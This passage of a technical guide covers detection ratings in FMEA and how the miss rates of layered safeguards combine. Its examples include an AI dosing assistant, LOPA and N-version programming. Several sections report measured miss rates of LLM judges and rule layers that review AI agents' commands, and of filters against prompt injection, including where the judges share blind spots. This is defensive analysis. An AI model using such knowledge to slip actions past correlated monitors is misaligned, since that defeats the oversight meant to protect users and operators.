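The recorded control can also fail by itself. Suppose a clinic has only two controls, a proven output filter that withholds answers automatically and rates 3, and a new grounding check that rates 7. At a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, the priority is Low. If a developer switches the filter off because of false alarms, the best remaining control is the 7 and the priority becomes High. The D box doesn't show that the Low priority depends on that one setting.

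Teams have good reason to follow Omnex's recommendation and write a rating beside each control, though many will be tempted to skip it. With those ratings, a reviewer can cross out the best control, read off the next rating and look up the priority that would follow. Omnex also expects teams to update the FMEA whenever a process changes, and removing or disabling a safeguard is such a change.

Older car-industry scales rated repeated inspection slightly better than a single inspection. The third edition of AIAG's manual, from 2001, rated a visual inspection 8 and a double visual inspection 7. The 2019 scale has no entry for double inspection. The one-point improvement would not change the priority under today's action priority table, which treats 7 and 8 the same.

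### Type of method or probability of detection

Martin Werdich, who wrote a German textbook on FMEA, objected in 2021 that the new scale no longer measures the probability of detection. The entries in the table support this, because they distinguish methods by whether the method is proven, whether a person or a machine applies it, and whether it stops the item. They indicate probability only through words such as "unlikely", "should" and "will", without figures.

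Bauer (1999), in *Objective Detection Ranking Guidelines for Performing Process Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, called the existing criteria very subjective, hard to apply consistently and easy to use for skewing the risk priority number. Bauer proposed basing the rating on whether the method detects the cause or the failure, how far from the source it does so, and whether the inspection is manual or automated. All three appear in the 2019 scale. People can agree on such facts more easily than on a probability, and can establish them before production starts.

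A probability scale shows what this approach gives up. Task Group 100 of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) drew one up for radiotherapy, where an undetected error can give a patient the wrong radiation dose. AAPM's *TG100 Implementation Guide* explains D as the likelihood that nobody detects the failure in time to prevent an error. The scale attaches a percentage to each rating:

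| D | Failures that go undetected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% or fewer |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 6 | 5% |
| 7 | 10% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 9 | 20% |
| 10 | More than 20% |

For each rating from 2 to 9, the scale gives a single figure, which a team can treat as an upper limit. The share of undetected failures grows twentyfold from rating 1 to 2 but by only a third from 8 to 9, so multiplying these ratings would make no more sense than multiplying the handbook's.

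The two scales can rank the same safeguards in opposite orders. The example below uses invented miss rates and assumes that the team has accepted all three methods as proven.

| Safeguard | Miss rate | Handbook D | Task Group 100 D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist reads every dose | 2% | 6 | 5 |
| Output filter withholds answers automatically | 15% | 3 | 8 |
| Grounding check gives a warning | 25% | 5 | 10 |

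The best-control rule picks the filter on the handbook's scale and the pharmacist on the Task Group 100 scale. If all three miss rates come from the same cases, at most 2% of wrong doses can get through, because the pharmacist misses only 2%. The handbook's D of 3 is based on the filter, which misses more than seven times as many. A strict team would not call a filter with a 15% miss rate proven and would rate it 7, but the scale leaves that decision to the team.

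The medical-physics scale also has drawbacks for AI. It was designed for a field with very low tolerance for undetected errors, and it assigns a 10 to every miss rate above 20%. A grounding check that misses 25% of wrong doses therefore gets the same rating as no check, and reducing a check's miss rate from 60% to 25% doesn't change its rating. The scale doesn't fit the action priority table either, because the table's boundaries at 4 and 6 would correspond to miss rates of 1% and 5%.

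The Task Group 100 scale also differs in a way that matters more for layered safeguards, because its D rates all the checks together. D covers failures that remain undetected throughout the treatment, so a backup that catches failures the other checks miss lowers D. If the grounding check and the pharmacist together let through 8 wrong doses in 100, D is 7, and it returns to 10 when the clinic ends the pharmacist's review.

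Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022), in *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, applied the scale to an invented imaging process in which a model analyses scans and a physician interprets the result. Their first pass follows the Task Group's method and ignores existing checks. They rate unreliable model output at O = 3, S = 8 and D = 10, for a risk priority number of 240. In a second pass, they would lower D because a wrong prescription requires both a faulty output and a physician who fails to notice it. They expect several barriers to lower D further and advise against relying on only one.

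This gives credit where the best-control rule gives none, but how much credit it gives is a matter of judgement. Mercolli and colleagues set D at 2 in the row where a faulty model output leads to a faulty interpretation by the physician. On their scale, that would mean only one such error in 500 goes unnoticed, but they present no data to support this. They warn readers not to use their values as a reference and question whether multiplying O, S and D is meaningful at all.

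Their example illustrates the best defence of the handbook's scale, which is that a team without measurements can only guess at a percentage, and the guess will look like a measurement. AAPM advises clinics not to worry too much about finding the perfect score and accepts that two groups may produce different analyses. Omnex likewise warns against comparing ratings between teams. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* collected 527 high-risk failure modes with a rating, 475 of them with a risk priority number, but advises against any analysis of the collected values because the studies used different scales and definitions.

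Leaving the miss rate off the worksheet is harder to justify for automated AI safeguards than for factory inspections, because the rate is easier to measure. A plant may have to wait months for enough defective parts to test a gauge, while a clinic can assemble a few hundred answers with known wrong doses and run its filter and grounding check on all of them in an afternoon. The handbook's rating still has to go in the D box, because the action priority table depends on it, but the team can write the measured rate next to the control's name and use it to help decide what "proven" means.

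### Scoring detectability in AI-written clinical summaries

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scales for text from a language model. It uses failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a close relative of FMEA, to assess AI-written summaries of hospital stays. A panel of eight experts from several disciplines drew up a list of failure modes from the literature and brainstorming, and the final version has 14. The scales for occurrence, severity and detectability each have five ratings instead of the usual ten.

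Reviewers then independently applied the framework, in two rounds, to 36 discharge summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had written from the real records of four patients at Geneva University Hospitals. Agreement improved between rounds, becoming moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present and good on the severity and detectability scores. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at a mean of 79.2 out of 100, which the study classes as good.

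The agreement on detectability is encouraging because it suggests that trained people can score AI errors consistently on a scale with few steps, which Bauer found lacking in the older car-industry criteria. But the scores could still be wrong, since reviewers can agree that a busy doctor would easily notice an error and all be mistaken. Testing this would require giving doctors summaries with known errors and counting how many they catch. The 36 summaries also covered only four patients, so the reviewers saw a narrow range of medical situations.

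A clinic that borrows the framework should not enter its scores as the handbook's D ratings. The action priority table uses ratings from 1 to 10, and doubling a 3 to get a 6 would place the check among the proven methods without testing it. The detectability score also rates the error in the text, so it can help a team decide which errors a reader is likely to overlook, but the filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist each still need their own rating.

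## Multiplying miss rates and what that assumes

The best-control rule gives a second safeguard no credit, while the product rule gives it full credit by multiplying the safeguards' separate miss rates. The result is the joint miss rate, the share of failures that gets past all of them. If the clinic's grounding check misses 25% of wrong doses and its pharmacist misses 30%, the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 7.5%.

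Multiplying miss rates appeals to engineers because the combined rate falls quickly. Three checks that each miss 20% of wrong doses have a calculated combined miss rate of 0.8%, and a fourth lowers it to 0.16%. The inputs are also easy to get, since each miss rate can come from a separate test or a vendor's brochure, without anyone running the checks together. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots, multiplies bypass rates estimated from the literature before discussing whether its layers are independent.

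### The exact rule

The exact calculation multiplies conditional miss rates, meaning each safeguard's miss rate on only the failures that the earlier safeguards missed.

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate on what A missed) × (C's miss rate on what A and B both missed) × …

Multiplying miss rates gives the combined miss rate for any set of safeguards, as long as each rate is measured on the failures that the earlier safeguards missed. If A misses 100 of 1,000 bad outputs, B misses 50 of those 100 and C misses 20 of those 50, the combined miss rate is 100/1,000 × 50/100 × 20/50 = 20/1,000. The product rule, which multiplies each safeguard's miss rate on all failures, is the special case in which each safeguard misses the same share of the failures that reach it as it does of all failures.

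The bad outputs that A misses are rarely a fair sample of all bad outputs, and the table shows how much this can matter. In every row, A and B each miss 100 of the same 1,000 bad outputs, and only the overlap between their misses changes.

| Bad outputs that both miss | B's conditional miss rate | Joint miss rate | Correlation (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | −0.11 |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 5% | 0.44 |
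| 100 | 100% | 10% | 1 |

The product rule gives the second row. Separate tests of A and B would give the same two results in all four rows, so they can't show a team which row it is in. The third row is plausible. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and together missed 5.2%, where the product rule predicts 1.1%.

The separate miss rates limit the joint miss rate. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two, which is why the best-control rule is cautious, and it cannot fall below their sum minus 100%. For good checks the sum is below 100%, so the lower limit is zero. But if A misses 70% of failures and B misses 60%, at least 30% must get past both.

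With three safeguards, knowing how much each pair's misses overlap is not enough to determine how many bad outputs get past all three. Suppose A, B and C each miss 100 of the 1,000 bad outputs and every pair has 50 misses in common. Anywhere from 0 to 50 outputs could get past all three. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a paper on safety bounds for AI agents, faces this problem in its caregiver robot example, where estimating how often all three layers fail together requires complete logs.

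### Correlation between two safeguards' misses

For two safeguards with miss rates m₁ and m₂, a single extra number closes the gap between the product and the true figure:

joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two safeguards' scores on the same failures, where a safeguard scores 1 for each failure it misses and 0 for each it catches. It is zero when a miss by one safeguard doesn't change the chance that the other misses, positive when their misses tend to fall on the same failures, and negative when they tend to fall on different ones.

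The formula follows from the scores. Multiplying a failure's two scores gives 1 only if both safeguards missed it, so the average of these products is the joint miss rate. An average of products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. Scores of 0 and 1 with average m have a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). In the third row of the table, the joint miss rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.05.

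The same correlation raises the combined miss rate by a much larger factor when the safeguards are good than when they are poor. The table uses a ρ of 0.1, which most people would call weak.

| Each safeguard's miss rate | Product rule | Joint miss rate at ρ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.109% | 10.9 |

The product rule is least trustworthy when it gives the lowest combined miss rates. A team that multiplies two miss rates of 1% and reports one failure in 10,000 needs much stronger evidence of independence than a team that multiplies two rates of 50%.

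Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give this formula for filters that protect language models and point out two limits. The first is that ρ cannot reach 1 unless the two miss rates are equal. If one check misses 10% and its backup misses 30%, including everything the first misses, ρ is only about 0.51. A reviewer who sees that value might think the backup is half useful when it adds nothing.

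The formula also assumes that both safeguards examine the same input in parallel. Many stacks run safeguards in sequence, and an early one may change the input to a later one, for example by rewriting the question. Multiplying the conditional miss rates still works if the team measures each rate on the input that reaches that safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed note that correlation reduces the gain from a second check but doesn't eliminate it, as long as the second check blocks some of the bad outputs that the first lets through. Correlation is therefore not a reason to remove the second check. In the third row of the table, adding B still halves the number of bad outputs that escape.

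### Where engineers do multiply

Chemical engineers have multiplied failure probabilities for about 30 years in a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst estimates how often something goes wrong (the initiating event) and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, the chance that the layer does not work when needed. In an FMEA, the initiating event's frequency belongs to occurrence, and the probability of failure on demand resembles a miss rate.

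*The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method* (Frederickson, 2002) reproduces a worked example from a draft international standard. In the example, a reactor loses its cooling water, pressure rises, a column ruptures and the vapour catches fire.

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss of cooling water | 0.1 per year |
| Controls on ignition sources | 0.1 |
| Control system shuts off the steam | 0.1 |
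| Operator responds to a low-flow alarm | 0.1 |
| Restricted access to the area | 0.1 |
| Relief valve | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.0000001 per year |

The draft then considers a different initiating event, a failure of the steam control loop. The control system gets no credit because it is what has failed, so the result is ten times higher. In the cooling-water case, the operator's alarm counts as a separate layer only because it runs through a different controller from the one that adjusts the steam.

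LOPA allows multiplication only for layers that pass a set of tests. The draft requires an independent protection layer to cut the risk at least tenfold, be available at least 90% of the time, target one specific hazardous event, be independent of the other layers, be dependable, and allow regular checks that it still works. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* adds independence from the initiating event. Its required attributes also include access security, which concerns who can alter a layer, and management of change, which concerns how the plant reviews alterations.

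*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, makes the tests more concrete. A layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time, so a high-level alarm on a tank counts as a layer only if someone or something also stops the flow. If two proposed layers share a component, such as a sensor, a valve or a human operator, they get one credit between them in the simplest form of LOPA. An alarm gets no credit if it depends on the same gauge whose failure caused the tank to overfill.

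Analysts often take the probabilities from published lists. Frederickson's list gives 0.1 for a control loop, 0.1 for an operator responding to an alarm, 0.01 for a relief valve, and between 0.5 and 1 for a person under stress. These figures are rough. *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, a chapter of the LOPA textbook, also uses 0.01 for a relief valve, but reports that relief valve values in the literature and industry range from 0.1 to 0.00001.

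### What the method's originators complain about

William Bridges and Art Dowell, principal authors of the 2001 textbook, now criticize how people use it. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes a major problem in which users pick values from a list without checking that their own equipment achieves them or maintaining it so that it continues to do so.

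A relief valve's own failure rate can understate how often the protection fails. Plants often fit a separate block valve next to the relief valve, which cannot work if someone has left the block valve shut. Several companies found block valves shut 1% to 4% of the time, even when they were tagged as open, while the relief valves themselves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time. A committee revising the guidance therefore set the failure probability at 0.1 for relief valves with such block valves until a site can prove that it does better. An AI filter can similarly be set to let answers through unchecked, and a vendor's test of the filter will not cover that failure.

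Another complaint is that organisations count layers as independent when they aren't. Some split one shutdown system into two on paper, although both halves share the same logic unit, which lowers the calculated risk. Others count two operators from the same team as separate layers, when the rule is to count any work group once per scenario. Even properly separate layers tend to get better or worse together, because the same managers run the maintenance and training for all of them.

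Bridges and colleagues consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 per year meaningless. Their evidence comes from nuclear power, where licensing studies predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, three of them never reported publicly. The five public ones alone would make the actual rate more than 500 times the prediction. The comparison is crude because it pools reactors of very different designs, but those differences probably don't account for so large a gap. The draft standard's example risk of one in ten million per year is a thousand times below their limit.

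That example also multiplies in the chance that vapour ignites and the chance that somebody is nearby. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (2026), a companion paper by the same three engineers, warns against this because sites cannot test these chances regularly and seldom notice when they change, and because the severity rating often reflects them already. Removing the two factors raises the draft's result a hundredfold. A clinic would make the same mistake if it multiplied its miss rates by a guessed 50% chance that the nurse notices an odd dose.

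### Testing the four safeguards as protection layers

For the clinic, the initiating event is the model writing a wrong dose. The table applies the LOPA tests to each safeguard.

| Safeguard | Stops the dose by itself | Independent of the model's error | Independent of the other checks | Open to regular testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Not once the model has written the dose | No, it is part of the model | Does not apply | Only by counting the model's errors |
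| Output filter with maximum doses | Yes, if the software withholds the answer | Yes, if the maximums come from a source the model does not use | Yes, if it shares no model or data with them | Yes, on stored answers |
| Grounding check | Yes, if the software withholds the answer | Not when the guide itself is wrong | Not if another check relies on the same guide | Yes, on stored answers |
| Pharmacist's review | Yes, if the answer waits for approval | Yes, if the pharmacist consults another source | Doubtful if the screen shows the check's verdict | Yes, with planted errors |

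Refusal training fails the independence test, which is consistent with its place in the prevention column. Whether the grounding check passes depends on the cause of the error. It is independent when the cause is a dropped decimal point, but not when the guide is out of date, because it checks the answer against that same guide.

Independence is hardest to show for the pharmacist. Slides from the British safety regulator's laboratory (HSE, 2016) describe implementing and demonstrating the independence of operators and their tasks as problematic, and formulas for dependence between people exist for this reason. Under the work-group rule, a second pharmacist on the same shift would also earn no separate credit.

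Even an independent check may be too weak to count in LOPA, which requires a tenfold reduction, or a miss rate of 10% or less. Neither the grounding check, which misses 25% of wrong doses, nor the pharmacist, who misses 30%, would qualify. An engineer who cites LOPA to justify multiplying these rates to get 7.5% would be using its arithmetic without following the rules that make it valid. Those rules also require the clinic to control who can change a filter's threshold and to review every model update from the supplier.

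### Drawing the stack as a fault tree

Bridges and colleagues say that LOPA cannot be used if layers are not independent, and that the analyst needs an event tree or a fault tree instead. A fault tree starts from the outcome to avoid, called the top event, and works down to its causes through gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains how to reduce a tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that can produce the top event.

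In the clinic's tree, the top event is a wrong dose reaching a nurse. An AND gate joins four events below it:

- The model writes a wrong dose.
- The output filter passes it.
- The grounding check passes it.
- The pharmacist approves it.

Each of these failures has its own causes, joined by OR gates. "The dosing guide is out of date" can appear under the model, the grounding check and, if the pharmacist uses the same guide, the pharmacist. The tree then has a minimal cut set of three events: the guide is out of date, the pharmacist relies on it, and the old dose is below the filter's maximum. The three checks on the model's answer therefore depend largely on whether the guide is up to date.

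The analyst can still multiply the miss rates, but only after separating out the shared cause. *Modelling complexity in system safety* (2025) does this for fault trees with shared components by calculating the probabilities separately for each state of the shared part. Here is an invented example with 1,000 wrong doses and two checks.

| Source of the error | Wrong doses | Grounding check misses | Pharmacist misses | Both miss |
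|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date guide | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Anything else | 900 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 190 | 170 | 89 |

Within each of the first two rows, the product rule gives the right answer: 100% × 80% of 100 is 80, and 10% × 10% of 900 is 9. Applied to the totals, it gives 19% × 17% of 1,000, or about 32 wrong doses instead of 89. An FMEA worksheet with a line for each cause already separates the cases this way, so measuring miss rates line by line removes one source of error. The team still has to assume that, within each line, the two checks miss independently.

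A shared cause can also be an event that disables both checks at once. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the safety systems of the Large Hadron Collider, adds a term for this to the probability that two barriers fail together. If c is the probability that a common cause defeats both, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure probabilities otherwise, the probability that both fail is c + (1 − c)q₁q₂. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of wrong doses, but an overloaded server lets 0.5% of answers through without running either check. The joint miss rate is then about 0.51%, roughly 50 times the 0.01% found by multiplying the two miss rates, and improving either check would barely change it.

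### The arithmetic in a 2026 book on AI governance

In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) apply the product rule to an insurance company's assistant. Their four layers are the model's own training and instructions, filters on its input and output, access controls on documents, and a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that has permission to act. They assign each layer an illustrative detection rate for each kind of problem.

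For direct prompt injection, in which a user types text meant to override the assistant's instructions, the model refuses 60% of attempts, the input filter stops 70% and the output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the three miss rates (40% × 30% × 50%) gives a combined miss rate of 6%. In an FMEA worksheet, the model's refusals belong under occurrence, so only the two filters' combined miss rate of 15% could inform the detection rating. The grounding check cuts invented answers from 30% of test questions to 12%, a miss rate of 40%.

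A simulation of 2,000 requests per category came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula. This confirms the multiplication, but it is not evidence that real layers fail independently, because the simulation uses the same assumed rates. The filters also block 4.9% of legitimate requests. False alarms add up across layers because any one layer can block a good answer. Overlap reduces the total, since two filters that wrongly block the same answers block fewer in total than two that block different ones.

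Darapaneni and colleagues describe three ways in which the arithmetic fails:

- Layers built from the same model family can fall for the same input.
- Filters that cannot read a language miss the same text, such as Telugu written in Latin script, so miss rates measured in English do not apply.
- An attack that gets through the channel between the two models in the fourth layer reduces the whole design to a single layer.

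They still consider the product a good starting point because it shows which problems have only one control. That use is sound even when misses overlap. In their example, only access control stops the assistant from retrieving documents the user may not see. The other layers miss 100% of those attempts, so the 2% result is access control's own miss rate and doesn't depend on assuming independence.

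## Why several safeguards miss the same cases

The first check has already caught the easy failures, so those that reach a second check are usually harder to catch than average. Multiplying the checks' individual miss rates therefore tends to understate the joint miss rate.

### Hard cases and easy cases

Suppose a clinic tests two checks on 10,000 wrong doses. In 9,000, the error is easy to spot, such as a dose ten times the one in the guide, and each check misses 2% of these. In the other 1,000, the error is hard to spot. For instance, the guide gives the dose per kilogram of body weight, and the answer gives a total that would suit a slightly heavier child. Each check misses 80% of these. Separate teams built the checks, with no shared code, model or data. On any single case, a miss by one check doesn't make a miss by the other more likely.

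| Wrong doses | Number | Each check misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9,000 | 180 | about 4 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 800 | 640 |
| Total | 10,000 | 980 | 644 |

Each check misses 9.8% of wrong doses, so the product rule gives a joint miss rate of 0.96%. The actual rate is 6.4%, nearly seven times as high. Of the 980 wrong doses that the first check misses, 800 (82%) are hard cases, so the second check misses 66% of the 980 rather than 9.8%.

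Further checks of the same quality help very little. A third lowers the joint miss rate from 6.4% to 5.1%, and the clinic would need eleven to reach the 0.96% that the product rule gives for two.

For any two checks that find the same cases equally hard, the joint miss rate is:

joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across cases

Two checks that each miss a case with probability θ both miss it with probability θ². The average of θ² across cases is the square of the average θ plus the variance of θ, which here is 0.0096 + 0.0548 = 0.0644. The product rule is exact only if the variance is zero, which means every case is equally hard.

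A test that reports only the 9.8% doesn't show this, because a check that missed 9.8% of both the easy and the hard cases would get the same score. Giving each cause its own worksheet line removes only some of the variation in difficulty. Even on the line for adult doses given to children, a dose five times too high is easier to notice than one 20% too high.

Difficult cases also limit the benefit of majority voting. Suppose the clinic runs three such checks and blocks an answer only when at least two flag it. On the hard cases most of the checks are wrong, so the majority vote is usually wrong too. About 9.1% of wrong doses get through, only slightly fewer than the 9.8% that get past one check. If the checks made errors independently, the figure would be 2.7%.

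### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write versions of the same program. A system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Advocates of the method expected the versions to fail independently because they were written separately.

Knight and Leveson reported a test of that expectation in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students wrote 27 programs from a single specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every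 program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment.

The researchers then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

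Being taught together can't explain why the students made the same mistakes, because every shared fault the researchers had examined appeared in programs from both universities. One was forgetting that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as if it is zero. Another, made by four students, was comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. When a questionnaire asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

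The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not carry over to other programs. But the student with the most experience with this type of software also wrote a program with several of the common faults, so inexperience probably doesn't fully explain them.

### Why separate work does not mean separate failures

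Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had published the mathematics the year before in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They imagined all the programmers who might write a given program and asked what share of them would get each input wrong. The clinic example above is their model with only two levels of difficulty.

Two coins illustrate how safeguards can miss the same cases without influencing each other. Under one condition, each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time, so independence predicts two tails in 25% of tosses. The true figure is 26%, because seeing one coin come up tails makes it more likely that the condition is the one that favours tails, and so that the other coin is tails too.

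A low failure rate is not evidence that checks fail independently. Two poor checks that each miss a random 30% of all cases satisfy the product rule. Two excellent checks can miss far more cases together than the rule predicts if their failures are concentrated on the same few hard cases. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's invented populations, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and even the worst inputs cause only one program in ten to fail. The average program fails twice in 10,000 runs. To bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, a designer who assumed independence would use five versions, but under the model seventeen are needed.

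The model assumes that everyone finds the same inputs hard, which is reasonable when all the teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption and let different teams use different methods, each with its own hard cases. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

joint miss rate = (A's miss rate) × (B's miss rate) + covariance of the two miss rates across cases

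The covariance is positive if cases that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be negative if cases that are hard for A are easy for B, and the two together then miss fewer cases than the product rule predicts.

A later version of the model, which covers ways of finding faults in a program, is the closest match to an FMEA's detection controls. In *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) applied it to an experiment on railway signalling software. One group of students learned to find faults by reading the code and another by running tests. Each student then examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. The table gives the share of faults missed by 27 code readers and 36 testers.

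| Method | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads the code | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One person runs tests | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two people read the code | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two people run tests | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reads the code, one runs tests | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Product rule for one of each | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Repeating a method always missed more faults than the product rule predicts. Two code readers of the first program would both miss 17% of its faults if their misses were independent, but the estimate is 23.5%. Mixing the methods missed about as many faults as predicted on the first program and fewer on the second. In that program, 94% of testers but only 15% of code readers missed one fault, and 81% of readers but only 28% of testers missed another.

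These joint figures are calculations, since nobody paired the students up. They assume that two people working separately miss any given fault independently, and they come from only 16 faults. Under that assumption, though, the advantage of mixing doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a and b are the chances that methods A and B miss a given fault, then a mixed pair misses it with probability ab, and the two repeated pairs miss it with probabilities a² and b². Because (a − b)² is never negative, ab is never more than the average of a² and b².

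### Shared models, training data and documents

Two checks can also miss the same cases because they share a component. If the same language model runs both the output filter and the grounding check, even under different instructions, text it misreads is likely to get past both. Different models can also make similar mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same public text and may tune them in similar ways.

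Training can produce a less obvious overlap between the assistant and its checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a method in which one AI model rates another's answers during training, and the two may start from the same base model. Such training removes only the errors that the rating model recognises. If the clinic's grounding check runs on a close relative of the rating model, most of the errors that reach it will be of the type it recognises poorly. Dung and Mai assessed seven techniques for making AI safe against seven general ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are common to several techniques. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure miss rates.

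A wrong source document has a more drastic effect, since a grounding check passes any answer that matches an out-of-date guide, and improving the model behind the check would not help. If 5% of the clinic's wrong doses come from errors in the guide, the grounding check will miss at least 5% of wrong doses, and so will any stack in which every check relies on that guide.

The same thing can happen when the guide is right but the search step fetches the wrong page. Suppose the assistant receives the adult table for a question about a child. If the software passes that table to the grounding check, the answer will match it. A check that runs its own search might find the children's table, though it may make the same mistake if it uses the same search engine.

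Checks can also share a gap, such as when neither a maximum-dose filter nor a number-only grounding check uses the patient's age. For each pair of checks, the team can write down what both depend on and what neither receives.

| Pair | What they have in common | A wrong dose that both can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI checks | Similar training | A dose in an unusual unit that both models misread |
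| Grounding check and a pharmacist who reads the passage on the screen | The guide | A dose copied from a replaced guide |
| Maximum-dose filter and a grounding check on numbers only | Neither uses the patient's age | An adult dose for a child |

### One rule layer and four AI judges

Yang's October 2026 study, in which a pair of AI judges together missed far more than the product rule predicts, also tested a different combination. It examines checks on AI agents, which are systems that run commands on a computer. The checks review each proposed command before it runs, since a single bad command can delete a company's database.

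Yang used 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a good check should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the command text. The others were four language models acting as judges, three versions of Claude and one recorded as GPT-5.5.

| Stack | Separate miss rates | Product rule | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
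| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

The rules look for strings of characters and the judges interpret what a command would do, so it makes sense that they miss different commands. Misses were clearly correlated in all six pairs of judges but in none of the four pairings of the rules with a judge. Yang found the same pattern after collecting the judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions, although some judges' miss rates changed a great deal. One Claude tier missed 95 of the 560 actions in the main collection and 21 in the repeat, which used an older version of the model.

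To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(typical miss rate of one layer)

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the separate rates. The two judges in the table are worth ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. If a judge's escalation to a human counts as a miss, any two judges are worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge are worth between 1.9 and 2.1.

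#### A layer can be independent and still weak

The rules' 13.4% miss rate is an average over three collections of test actions. The developers tuned the rules on one collection and added new rules after failures on another, and on these two the rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions. The third covered cloud services, access rights and software deployment, which the rules were not written for, and they missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions, or 52.9%. A layer with that miss rate lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

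Tests of the clinic's maximum-dose filter could mislead the team in the same way. If the team tests it on the medicines someone had in mind when writing the limits, it will look excellent, but it may have no limit for a medicine the clinic starts to use next year.

#### Accuracy alone did not predict the benefit

Yang also measured what each layer adds to a stack of three judges. For each of the four possible trios, the study counted the dangerous actions that the trio missed and the new layer caught, then added up the four counts, so an action can count more than once. Escalations again count as misses.

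| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Newly caught, over four trios |
|---|---|---|
| The 174 rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| The same rules plus a set for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A crude list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge are about equally accurate, but the rules catch four times as many of the actions that the other judges miss. The extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but did not improve the stack, because the judges already caught nearly all the same actions. A team that chose its next safeguard by miss rate would have added those rules and gained no protection. A list that misses six in seven dangerous actions still caught a few that three language models had missed.

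#### Why this does not establish independence

Seven joint misses in 560 are too few to confirm the product rule for mixed stacks, even though the observed rate of 1.3% is close to the predicted 1.4%. The data are compatible with a true joint miss rate anywhere between about 0.5% and 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the prediction.

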